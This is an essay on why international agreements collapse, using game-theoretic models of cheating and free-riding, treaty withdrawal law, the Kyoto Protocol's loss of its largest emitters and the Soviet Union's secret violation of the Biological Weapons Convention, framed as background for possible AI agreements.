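# International Agreements That Collapsed, and What Their Failures Suggest for Agreements on AI

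## What does it mean for an agreement to collapse?

States often agree to limit something that each of them would like to do while the others hold back. Over the past century they have agreed to limit battleships, biological weapons, nuclear missiles and greenhouse gases, and similar agreements are now being proposed for the most capable AI systems. States usually make these agreements by treaty, which the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines as a written agreement between states governed by international law. Some treaties last for generations, while others fail. Sometimes a treaty fails publicly, as when a member gives notice of withdrawal, and sometimes it stays in force while a member quietly ignores it.

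### Why a state may break an agreement that it wants

Suppose that states A and B agree not to build a certain weapon. Each can keep the agreement or break it. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) treats this choice as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. The table below has the structure of Fearon's model, with invented numbers. Each cell gives A's yearly gain or loss first, then B's.

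| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 1, 1 | −8, 4 |
| **A breaks it** | 4, −8 | −2, −2 |

If B keeps the agreement, A gets 4 by breaking it and 1 by keeping it. If B breaks it, A loses 2 by breaking it too and 8 by keeping it. So A does better by breaking the agreement whatever B does, and B can reason the same way. Both then break it and lose 2 a year each, when they could have gained 1 each by keeping it. Even a government that doesn't want to get ahead may break the agreement, because it has reason to fear losing 8 if the other side breaks it first.

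States meet again and again, however, and a state that breaks an agreement can expect the others to respond. In Fearon's model the cheat enjoys its advantage only during a detection lag, the time the other side needs to notice and react, after which both sides break the agreement for good. A state will keep its word if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

where r is the rate at which it discounts the future, Δ the detection lag, a the gain from breaking the agreement alone, c the cost when both break it, and z the gain from mutual restraint. With the numbers above, the right-hand side is ln 2, or about 0.69. A government that discounts the future at 10% a year would therefore keep the agreement if the other side could catch it within about seven years. Raise the gain from breaking it alone from 4 to 7, and the limit drops to about four years. If detection and response were instant, cheating would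 bring nothing.

That result applies to two states and assumes that they never renegotiate. Real governments do, which makes a threat of endless punishment hard to believe. The economist Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that when three or more parties can renegotiate, there may be no treaty that sustains full cooperation.

Larger groups also make it easier to free-ride, or benefit from others' restraint without sharing its cost. A country that cuts its carbon emissions pays for the whole cut but receives a small part of the benefit. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes an early example. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20% cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, and Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to make that cut at home. None of them did, and world emissions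 rose by 32% through 2004.

Every state can join a treaty and still free-ride by promising very little, so a long list of members is weak evidence of success. In 2008 nearly every country belonged to the United Nations climate convention of 1992 and, as Barrett observed, all of them complied with it perfectly, because it did not oblige them to cut emissions. Such an agreement lacks depth, meaning that its parties do roughly what they would have done without it.

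People who make contracts within a country can rely on courts and police, but states have no equivalent above them. According to its flyer *The Court at a glance*, the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and it cannot take up a case on its own initiative. Its judgments bind the parties to a case, and over 300 treaties contain a clause by which members accept its jurisdiction in advance. But its jurisdiction still depends on the states' consent, and no institution has the power to make them comply.

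An agreement between states must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that each member prefers to keep it, given what the others would do if it left. The threat of retaliation can achieve this. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union then prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due. But punishment usually hurts the punisher too, so governments are least likely to carry out the large penalties that would deter a large temptation. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, modeled treaty membership under the constraint that agreements must be self-enforcing, and concluded that such agreements achieve little when many countries are involved.

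### From signature to withdrawal

A government that signs a treaty has usually not yet accepted its obligations. It accepts them by ratifying the treaty, which often requires a parliament's approval first. Between signing and ratifying, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the government to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The treaty must also enter into force, under the conditions set in its text. The Vienna Convention, for example, dates from May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. A state for which a treaty is in force is a party to it and must carry it out in good faith.

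A breach does not end a treaty by itself. When one side of a two-party treaty commits a material breach, meaning that it repudiates the treaty or violates a provision essential to its purpose, the other side may terminate or suspend it. In a treaty with many parties, the rest can do so by unanimous agreement. One party may also suspend the treaty for itself if the treaty is of a kind, such as a disarmament treaty, where one state's breach radically changes every party's position. In the payoff table, the law lets the victim move from −8 to −2 but gives it no way to get back to 1.

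Withdrawal is the lawful way for a state to leave a treaty. The legal scholar Helfer explains in *Terminating Treaties* that a treaty between two parties ends when one leaves, whereas a treaty with many parties normally continues among those that remain. Most withdrawal clauses set a notice period, commonly six or twelve months, during which the departing state must keep following the rules. Few clauses require a reason. Arms control treaties tend to require one, but the requirement is mild. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, either party could leave if it judged for itself that "extraordinary events" had "jeopardized its supreme interests".

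A state may not leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the main United Nations treaty on civil and political rights, which has no such clause. The UN Secretary-General and the UN's Human Rights Committee rejected the attempt, and in 2000 North Korea submitted its overdue report under the treaty.

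International law rarely lets a state out of a treaty because circumstances have changed. A party may invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties had not foreseen it, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state that has merely grown stronger and now dislikes its terms will rarely meet that test, so it has to renegotiate, use the withdrawal clause or cheat.

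### Collapse, expiry, replacement and erosion

An agreement collapses when it stops restraining the states whose restraint mattered, whether or not it stays legally in force. A treaty can collapse while still in force, as when a major party secretly builds the weapon it forbids. Former parties may also keep observing a treaty's limits after it has legally ended.

Applying the definition takes judgement about whose restraint mattered and what those states would have done without the agreement. The definition also fits awkwardly where a crucial state never joined. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, but did not ratify it, so the protocol could hardly stop restraining a country it had never bound. It still makes sense to count Kyoto among the failures, since the agreement lost the American restraint that its negotiators had counted on.

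A treaty expires when it ends on a date its parties fixed in advance. Expiry need not be a failure. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its parties extended it indefinitely. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, entered into force in 2011. The two governments extended it in 2021, but it expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor (*Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ).

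Days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither Russia nor the United States would do anything drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), reported that Moscow had offered to prolong the limits and that Washington had declined to hold talks under present conditions. The legal limits have ended, but whether the two governments are still showing restraint depends on what they now deploy, and neither has a binding promise from the other.

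When members leave an agreement to replace it, they can appear to be abandoning it. In the mid-1990s the United States and the European Communities, the most important members of the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, withdrew from it. Helfer explains that they did so to ratify the agreement that created the WTO, and developing countries had to accept its broader package of obligations. The rules on trade expanded with this change.

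Erosion is slower and harder to date. The parties stay in the treaty and its text stays the same, but they interpret its limits more loosely, report late or excuse one another's lapses. Erosion becomes collapse when the important parties would behave no differently without the treaty. Observers often disagree about when that happened, even years later.

### Causes and routes

These agreements have repeatedly failed in three ways. Relative power can shift, so that a bargain that once suited both sides no longer suits one of them. A party can cheat in secret. Or a party can withdraw lawfully, which is uncommon but a normal part of treaty practice. Helfer counts 1,546 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004.

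A shift in power is a cause of collapse because it can give a state a reason to want out of a treaty. Secret cheating and lawful withdrawal are routes, or ways of acting on that wish, so more than one of the three can contribute to the same collapse. Other causes include the burden of compliance, a change of government, and the suspicion that another state is cheating. Other routes include declining to join a treaty and letting it expire.

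Fearon's model helps connect the two. He treats the more powerful state as the one that would lose less without an agreement, and he notes that bargaining can reopen after a deal when relative power shifts. Suppose that A grows stronger, and its loss without the agreement falls from 2 a year to nothing. The detection lag at which A would still keep its word then falls from about seven years to under three, so the same inspections that used to be good enough are now too slow. If A grows stronger still, and would gain more than 1 a year without the agreement, it can give notice and withdraw openly instead of cheating in secret.

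The number of parties affects which route a state chooses. In a two-party treaty, a state that withdraws openly also frees its rival, so it gives up the chance to be the only one that builds. Open withdrawal makes sense there if the state now prefers a world without the treaty, or believes that its rival is already cheating and leaving it with the −8 payoff. In a treaty with many parties, a state can withdraw and still benefit from the restraint of those that stay, which makes withdrawal a form of free-riding.

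Closing one route may also push states towards another. Helfer argues that withdrawal clauses encourage governments to deal openly with changed circumstances when they might otherwise stay in and violate the treaty in secret. One case can also involve more than one route. The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, after accusing Russia of secretly building a banned missile.

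The table lists the main cases and their legal status as of October 2026. It summarizes the causes briefly, and some of them are disputed.

| Agreement | Dates | Cause | Route | Still legally in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington and London naval treaties | Signed 1922 and 1930; ended 1936 | Japan's growing power and its rejection of a smaller fleet | Lawful withdrawal, then expiry | No |
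| Biological Weapons Convention | Signed 1972; in force 1975 | Soviet pursuit of a military advantage, with little risk of detection | Secret cheating | Yes |
| ABM Treaty | Signed 1972; ended 2002 | US wish for missile defences after the Soviet Union's fall | Lawful withdrawal | No |
| INF Treaty | Signed 1987; ended 2019 | Russian interest in banned missiles; US concern about China, which was not a party | Alleged secret cheating by Russia, then lawful US withdrawal | No |
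| Kyoto Protocol | Adopted 1997; in force 2005 | Cost of cuts, with no limits on developing countries | United States stayed out; Canada withdrew lawfully | Yes, but its last emission limits ended in 2020 |
| New START | Signed 2010; in force 2011; ended 2026 | US–Russian hostility; US wish to include China | Russian suspension, then expiry | No |
| Paris Agreement | Adopted 2015; in force 2016 | Changes of government in the United States | Lawful US withdrawal, twice | Yes; whether it will collapse is open |

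## Why did the Kyoto Protocol lose its largest emitters?

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997 to add binding emissions limits to the 1992 climate convention. States could lawfully and openly avoid limits under the protocol. The United States never ratified it, Canada withdrew sixteen days before the first limits expired, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand remained parties but refused new limits for the years after 2012.

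### The design of 1997

The protocol limited the emissions of 38 countries, which were either industrialized or what the UN calls "economies in transition" (Russia and other formerly communist states). Each accepted a ceiling on six greenhouse gases for the first commitment period, 2008 to 2012, usually set as a percentage of its 1990 emissions. *Targets for the first commitment period*, from the secretariat of the 1992 UN climate convention (UNFCCC), lists cuts of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States, and 6% for Japan and Canada. Russia, Ukraine and New Zealand only had to stay at their 1990 level, and Iceland could emit 10% more. The fifteen countries then in the EU divided their joint cut among themselves, so Germany had to cut its emissions by 21% while Portugal could increase its by 27%.

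The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions limits for developing countries. The climate convention's members had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that the coming negotiation would place no new commitments on these countries, because rich countries bore more of the responsibility for climate change. The conference paper *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* describes the plan as bringing developing countries in later or helping them industrialize with cleaner technology that rich countries would have developed by then.

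A country could emit more than its ceiling at home and still comply with the protocol. Each country with a ceiling received allowances, one per tonne of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in another gas, and a country that emitted too much could buy spare allowances from one that emitted less. It could also pay for emission cuts abroad, including in developing countries through the Clean Development Mechanism, and count the resulting credits. Because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, trading lets countries make the cheapest cuts first. It also meant that any country with a generous ceiling had spare allowances to sell.

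Under Article 25, the protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialized and ex-communist states responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. A government could therefore ratify early without fear that the treaty would take effect while most of its competitors were not bound.

The parties settled the penalty for missing a target in December 2005. Under the compliance rules the UNFCCC published, a country that emitted more than its target allowed could keep buying allowances for a hundred days after the expert review of its final data. If it still had too few, an enforcement branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its next-period allowance for every excess tonne, require a plan for getting back on target, and suspend its right to sell allowances. A country 50 million tonnes over its target would have its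 next allowance cut by 65 million tonnes, which resembles a five-year loan at about 5.4% annual interest.

### Two objections from Washington

The US Senate objected before the negotiators met in Kyoto. On 25 July 1997, it passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to none, with five senators not voting, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997). John Kerry, Edward Kennedy and Joe Biden all voted for it. In the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997), the senators opposed signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting specific limits for developing countries in the same period. They expected developing countries to emit more than rich ones as early as 2015, and they feared losing jobs and trade.

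The resolution had no legal force, but a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Its first condition also contradicted the Berlin decision, so the negotiators had no mandate to satisfy it. American diplomats in Kyoto still accepted the 7% cut. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate.

Clinton's successor, George W. Bush (2001), wrote in his *Letter to Members of the Senate on the Kyoto Protocol* of 13 March that he opposed the protocol because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the US economy. The 80% only makes sense as a share of population, not emissions, since the United States alone emitted about 17% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005. Two weeks later, Bush repeated both reasons beside the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, and added that he would not accept a plan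 that hurt American workers, as the environmental news service edie reported in *Bush pulls out of Kyoto Protocol*.

Limits on China and India would have answered the complaint about fairness and reduced the risk that factories would move there, but they would not have lowered the cost of the American cut itself. The Senate and Bush each cited both fairness and cost, so we can't tell from their statements which mattered more. A government that mainly dislikes the cost also has a motive to talk about fairness.

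### Russia's deciding vote

Once the United States had refused to ratify, the 55% condition became hard to meet. A table after the treaty text in UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol* lists the 1990 emissions that counted towards it. The United States had about 36% of the total and Russia about 17%. Without the United States, the remaining countries had 64%, and without Russia as well they had 47%, so Russia could block the protocol by not ratifying it.

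Russia had already obtained good terms in 1997. Its ceiling was its 1990 emissions level, although its emissions had since fallen far below that as Soviet industry collapsed. Carbon Market Watch (2013), a campaign group, points out that many former communist countries were already well below their ceilings when they accepted them. Critics call the resulting spare allowances "hot air" because they came without any effort to cut emissions. According to *Collective Reciprocity*, many observers think Russia and Ukraine took part because of the prospect of selling these allowances. The American refusal gave Russia more leverage, but it also removed what would probably have been the largest buyer, so Russia had less to gain from the market.

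In May 2004 the European Union, which was eager to bring the protocol into force, agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the WTO. President Putin said this would help ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. It is hard to say how much the trade deal contributed, but Russia had the leverage to ask for something in return. Any entry threshold can create this leverage, because the fewer large states remain outside, the more each of them can demand for joining.

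### Canada leaves before the count

Canada, which had promised a 6% cut in emissions, gave notice of withdrawal on 15 December 2011. *Collective Reciprocity* summarizes its reasons as the high cost of complying and the protocol's ineffectiveness against climate change. The second was hard to dispute by then, since neither China nor the United States, the two largest emitters, had a limit under the protocol.

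After three years as a member, any party could leave on one year's notice. Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, a year after it gave notice and 16 days before the first commitment period ended. UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014), which draws on a legal briefing, explains that the enforcement branch could judge a country's total emissions only after the period had ended, when Canada was no longer a party. If Canada had waited until January 2012 to give notice, it would still have been a party when the period ended.

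The protocol's compliance committee also had a facilitative branch, which advised countries and warned them early. In February 2012 its chairperson wrote to Canada about the target it seemed likely to miss. Canada's climate ambassador replied in April that his country would no longer be a party when compliance was assessed, and that he saw "little value in further engagement". The branch dropped the matter. In July 2013 the enforcement branch discussed whether to take up the case, but several members doubted that it had the authority.

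Canada's withdrawal arguably did not end all its obligations. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws from a treaty need not perform it any further, but keeps obligations that arose from carrying it out beforehand. The UNFCCC secretariat considered whether Canada might still owe emissions reports, and what the enforcement branch could do if so. The branch could demand a plan to correct any breach, but would have no legal recourse if Canada refused to write one. It could suspend Canada from the carbon market, but Canada had already stopped taking part.

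Withdrawal was the simplest way to avoid the surcharge, but a party could also avoid it without withdrawing. The deduction came out of the next period's allowance, so a party that accepted no target for that period had nothing to deduct from. A party that accepted a target would negotiate it knowing the size of its deduction, and could hold out for an extra 65 million tonnes to offset a deduction of 65 million. Losing the right to sell allowances mattered little to a country that had exceeded its target, because it had none to spare.

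The penalty was also slow. Final data for the first period became available only at the end of 2015, almost eight years after the period began. In the first numerical example of Fearon's model, cheating is deterred only if it is detected within about seven years. Other governments could see Canada's annual emissions much sooner, but the rules gave them no way to respond to the overshoot any earlier.

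A heavier surcharge would not have kept Canada in the Kyoto Protocol. Canada expected to miss its target, so raising the rate from 1.3 to 2 would have increased its penalty for staying without changing the consequences of leaving.

### A second round with fewer members

In December 2012, in Doha, the parties adopted an amendment with much stricter limits for 2013 to 2020. The average target went from a cut of about 3% to one of nearly 20%, according to *Collective Reciprocity*. Japan, Russia and New Zealand took no second target, which the paper attributes to the stricter terms. Japan had announced its decision two years earlier, arguing that a second round without the United States and China would be neither fair nor effective, and Russia argued much the same. New Zealand instead made a pledge under the 1992 convention.

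Belarus and Kazakhstan accepted limits for the second period, but this did not make up for the departures. By a rough sum of the country figures in *Collective Reciprocity*, states with first-period limits emitted about 27% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2005, while states with second-period limits emitted about 13% in 2012. Part of the drop came from the departures and part from emissions growth elsewhere, particularly in Asia.

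The Doha Amendment needed acceptance by three quarters of the protocol's parties, which took eight years. In the meantime, the European Union applied its own limits. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to govern, although *Collective Reciprocity* describes it as never having taken effect. By then, governments had turned to the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target.

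### Why the stable group is small

The governments that stayed out or left had domestic reasons, but Barrett's 1994 model of treaty membership shows why a treaty like Kyoto would have trouble keeping its members even if they all wanted to protect the climate. A small numerical example illustrates the mechanism.

Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to cut emissions. Cutting costs a state 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 4. A state that cuts alone loses 6, so none does. If all ten cut, each gains 40 at a cost of 10, leaving it 30 better off.

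Suppose some of them sign a treaty and the members do whatever is best for them jointly. Two members would each pay 10 and receive 8, so they don't cut. Three members would each pay 10 and receive 12, so they cut and each gains 2. This treaty is stable because if one member left, the other two would stop cutting, and the gain of the one that left would fall from 2 to zero.

A fourth member would gain 6 inside the treaty, but it leaves because the other three would still gain from cutting, and it would get 12 without cutting its own emissions. The same reasoning applies at every larger size. A member of a ten-state treaty gains 30 but could get 36 by leaving, since the other nine would keep cutting. Only a treaty of three is stable. Its members gain 2 each and the seven outsiders gain 12 each, for a total of 90, compared with 300 if all ten states cut.

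Changing the benefit of a cut gives a less intuitive result:

| Benefit of one state's cut to each state | Members in the stable treaty | Total gain with that treaty | Total gain if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 80 | 200 |
| 4 | 3 | 90 | 300 |
| 6 | 2 | 100 | 500 |

As emissions cuts become more valuable, the stable treaty has fewer members and achieves a smaller share of what was possible, which falls from 40% to 30% to 20%. This happens because fewer states are enough to make cutting worthwhile, and the others can rely on them to keep cutting.

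The model also shows that a compliance penalty can deter cheating without deterring withdrawal. Suppose a four-member treaty fines any member 20 for failing to cut. A member that keeps its promise gains 6. One that breaks it gets 12 from the others' cuts but pays the fine, ending up at −8. One that leaves gets 12 and pays no fine. Canada could likewise avoid a penalty by leaving in 2011. To keep the fourth state in, the other members would have to lower its payoff from leaving by more than 6, for instance with tariffs on its exports.

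*Collective Reciprocity* draws a related distinction between two kinds of retaliation. Countries in a trade agreement can withdraw market access from a country that breaks the rules without affecting the others, as the European Union was ready to do over the American steel tariffs. A country that retaliates by abandoning its own climate policy harms everybody, including the countries that kept their commitments. The one benefit Kyoto could deny an offender was access to the carbon market, but according to the paper this penalty was poorly designed and unenforceable.

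Kyoto's first period held far more states than the handful the model would predict. But real states differ, and many had little to lose by staying. The European Union required its members to join and offered inducements to some of its neighbours. Most of the former communist countries had ceilings that cost them nothing. The model fits better for countries that faced a costly cut and no such pressure, most clearly the United States and Canada.

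### What the protocol did to emissions

According to *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016), all 36 countries that stayed and took part fully complied, at least by the protocol's own accounting. Only nine emitted more at home than their targets allowed, and they covered the difference with allowances or credits from abroad. The surcharge therefore never applied to anyone.

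As a group, the participating countries beat their joint target by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. Shishlov and colleagues attributed 2.2 billion tonnes of that to hot air. Favourable rules for counting forests and land use contributed another 0.4 billion. The group would still have met its target without either one of these, but together they slightly exceed the whole margin. Carbon Market Watch, working from an earlier estimate, put the surplus for the full five years at over 13 billion tonnes, of which Russia held 5.8 billion and Ukraine 2.6 billion. If countries had used all of it, those with second-period targets would have needed no further cuts until well after 2020.

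The collapse of the Soviet economy therefore explains most of the margin by which the group beat its target. The recession after 2008 also reduced emissions in western Europe and elsewhere. That leaves only a small part of the margin for climate policy to explain, and Shishlov and colleagues did not try to measure it.

If the United States and Canada had taken part, the surplus of allowances would have shrunk by an estimated 1 billion tonnes a year, to some 1.4 billion. In hindsight, the whole original group could have complied without any further cuts if the Americans and Canadians had bought the former communist countries' spare allowances. That weakens the claim that the protocol would have seriously harmed the American economy. But nobody in 2001 could foresee the recession, and paying Russia for allowances that represented no real cuts would have been hard to defend in Congress.

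Compliance doesn't show that the protocol changed anything, so researchers have tried to compare participants' emissions with what they would have been without the treaty. Maamoun (2019) estimated that participants emitted about 7% less than they otherwise would have, and Grunewald and Martínez-Zarzoso (2016) found an effect of similar size, but Almer and Winkler (2017) found very little effect.

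*Collective Reciprocity* concludes that the Kyoto Protocol had no effect on emissions. It compares participants with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of countries without targets, chosen so that its emissions followed the same path as the participants' before 2005. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect of the treaty. The gap was initially large, equal to about 25% of 1990 emissions, but it vanished when the analysis accounted for income and democracy, which also predict well which countries accepted targets. On this reading, rich democracies were already heading towards lower emissions, and their targets mostly reflected that trend.

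That second estimate is close to zero but very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from roughly 16% of 1990 emissions below the control to 18% above it. A 7% reduction is well within that range, so the paper has not shown that Maamoun was wrong. As a check, the paper applies the same method to the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a family of refrigerant gases, and finds a clear reduction. But the standard error there was less than half as large, so the check doesn't prove that the method could have detected a modest effect of Kyoto.

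The paper counts Canada as a participant that failed to comply. Maamoun leaves Canada out because it withdrew, which makes the treaty look better. The paper also measures the treaty's effect from 2005, when the protocol entered into force, so any cuts governments began after agreeing to their targets in 1997 would count as part of the earlier trend rather than as an effect of the treaty.

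## How did the Soviet Union hide a weapons programme from the Biological Weapons Convention?

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. It violated the convention from the time it entered into force in March 1975 until the Soviet state dissolved in 1991, running the largest biological weapons programme any country is known to have had. It could have lawfully withdrawn on three months' notice, but its main rivals had given up these weapons, and staying in let it build them without giving those rivals a reason to start again.

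### A ban without inspectors

The convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins, except for peaceful or protective purposes and in amounts that suit those purposes. Analysts call this rule the general purpose criterion. According to CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026), the rule extends the ban to pathogens that nobody has discovered yet, so new science doesn't make it obsolete. But it also means that the same bacteria can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons plant, so an inspector who finds them still has to work out what they are for.

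The convention provides for no inspectors. An early British draft banned research on biological weapons and allowed on-site checks, but Leitenberg (2014) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions. The United States had little reason to insist on them. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in November 1969 without asking for anything in return, partly because his advisers saw little use for such weapons in a country that had nuclear ones. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors in most arms negotiations of the period.

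A party that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. All parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the Council opens. But the Soviet Union, as one of the Council's five permanent members, could veto an investigation into its own laboratories. Russia was the first government to complain to the Council under this procedure, in 2022.

### Biopreparat

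Soviet work on biological weapons began in 1928. At the end of 1971, while diplomats were finishing the treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion that would use new genetic engineering techniques.

The 15th Directorate of the General Staff managed the Ministry of Defence's biological weapons institutes, and the ministries of agriculture and health had others. Biopreparat, a new organization that looked civilian, ran much of the rest. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, describes it as a body created to manage a top secret programme code-named Ferment. Leitenberg estimates that the whole system had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a military testing site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the plants were ready to start large-scale production within a year of an order.

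Biopreparat's cover was partly true. About 15% of the work at its institutes was civilian, which gave local people and junior staff a plausible account of what went on there. Employees who needed a fuller explanation were told they were working on defences against biological attack, which the convention allows. Only a small group officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At one institute, about 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

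Many Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the convention. The party newspaper Pravda reported that the convention had entered into force but did not print the articles that set out the ban. Scientists at the military institutes knew about the convention, but their superiors told them that the United States was cheating too. Igor Domaradsky, who headed the programme's research council, thought that anyone but a child would have understood what the work was for.

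The programme was also partly hidden from senior Soviet officials. By 1990 only about four people in the leadership knew everything about it, among them Mikhail Gorbachev and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had to find out more before he could deal with American questions. Leitenberg says that military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev and the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, so even the people who were supposed to control the programme didn't always have accurate information about it.

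### An outbreak in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was possible because people can catch anthrax from infected cattle. American officials suspected that bacteria had escaped from a military microbiology institute in the city. Foreign investigators had no access to the city, and the KGB had confiscated hospital records.

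The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times. The Soviet foreign ministry responded by accusing them of damaging the convention and détente, the easing of tension between the two countries. Soviet health officials presented the meat story abroad in the late 1980s, and some American scientists found it credible, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had advised the Nixon administration to give up biological weapons.

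Meselson was able to check the story after the Soviet Union fell. His team interviewed survivors and victims' relatives and mapped where the victims had been in the days before the outbreak. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military institute. Livestock had died of anthrax farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat sold around the city was unlikely to have produced this pattern. The team concluded in *Science* in 1994 that an aerosol had escaped from the institute.

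That settled the cause of the outbreak fifteen years after it happened. Even in 1979, proof of a leak would not have proved a breach of the convention, which allows military laboratories to keep anthrax bacteria for work on vaccines. An investigator would also have needed to know how much the institute held and why.

American intelligence was too weak to fill the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book, quotes their judgement that information on Soviet activities was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only somewhat better in the 1980s. The United States had also damaged its credibility by accusing the Soviet Union of supplying toxin weapons for use in Southeast Asia, on evidence that many scientists rejected. Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned more from interviewing former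 Soviet scientists and other sources than from declassified American records.

### Two defectors and an admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments now had an insider's account, and in the spring of 1990 they asked Moscow to close the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President Bush, Prime Minister Thatcher and other senior officials pressed Gorbachev and Shevardnadze about it as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it.

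Biopreparat and the Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised Soviet weapons development, wrote the official denial in reply to the first British and American protest. Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy director, delivered it to the foreign ministry. By his account, the deputy foreign minister told him that he knew who Alibekov was and that nothing in the reply was true.

Britain and the United States kept their evidence private. They were negotiating with Gorbachev over nuclear weapons and the reunification of Germany, and didn't want to weaken him when he was already losing control of the country. In Fearon's model, a state that detects cheating stops restraining itself too. But the United States had given up biological weapons because it saw little use for them, and building them again would have been a costly way to punish the Soviet Union. Its main way to respond was diplomatic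 pressure.

The prospect of inspections seems to have had more effect on Moscow than the protests did. By November 1986, three years before Pasechnik defected, the Politburo was discussing whether to destroy its biological stockpiles. Negotiations on a chemical weapons treaty had raised the possibility that foreign inspectors would visit Soviet sites. But the Politburo planned to keep the rest of the programme, and the destruction apparently didn't start until late 1989.

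Boris Yeltsin, who became head of an independent Russia at the start of 1992, publicly admitted under American pressure that an offensive programme had existed and had continued into that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers who had run it. Leitenberg reports that he did neither, and that the same officers had advised him to continue it.

Later in 1992, after more people had defected from the programme, Britain and the United States said that it was still running. In September they pushed Russia into signing the Trilateral Statement, which promised them access to Russia's military biological sites. Alibekov, who had worked near the top of the programme and later called himself Ken Alibek, defected that autumn. His account helped show how large the programme had been, but it couldn't settle whether the programme had really ended, because he could only describe what he had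 seen before he left.

British and American experts visited some sites between 1991 and 1994. Their Soviet and then Russian hosts gave false explanations, but the visitors saw enough to confirm what their governments already believed. The visits to the military laboratories never took place. The three governments had agreed to reciprocal visits, and Russian negotiators demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas and insisted on settling definitions and detailed rules before anyone could enter a Russian military site. The talks stopped in 1996.

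American and European aid programmes helped convert the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work, which also gave outsiders access to them. When Leitenberg wrote in 2014, the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, and he could not say whether the programme had definitively ended.

### Why the Soviet Union cheated

When the United States gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union had a chance to gain an advantage. This fits Fearon's model, in which a state does best if it arms alone. But it is unclear how the Soviet military expected to use the weapons. Leitenberg found that Soviet systems for delivering them could not reach the continental United States, so the likely targets were China and Europe, including NATO forces there. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons for a war with any of them. Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that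 the programme added nothing to the country's security.

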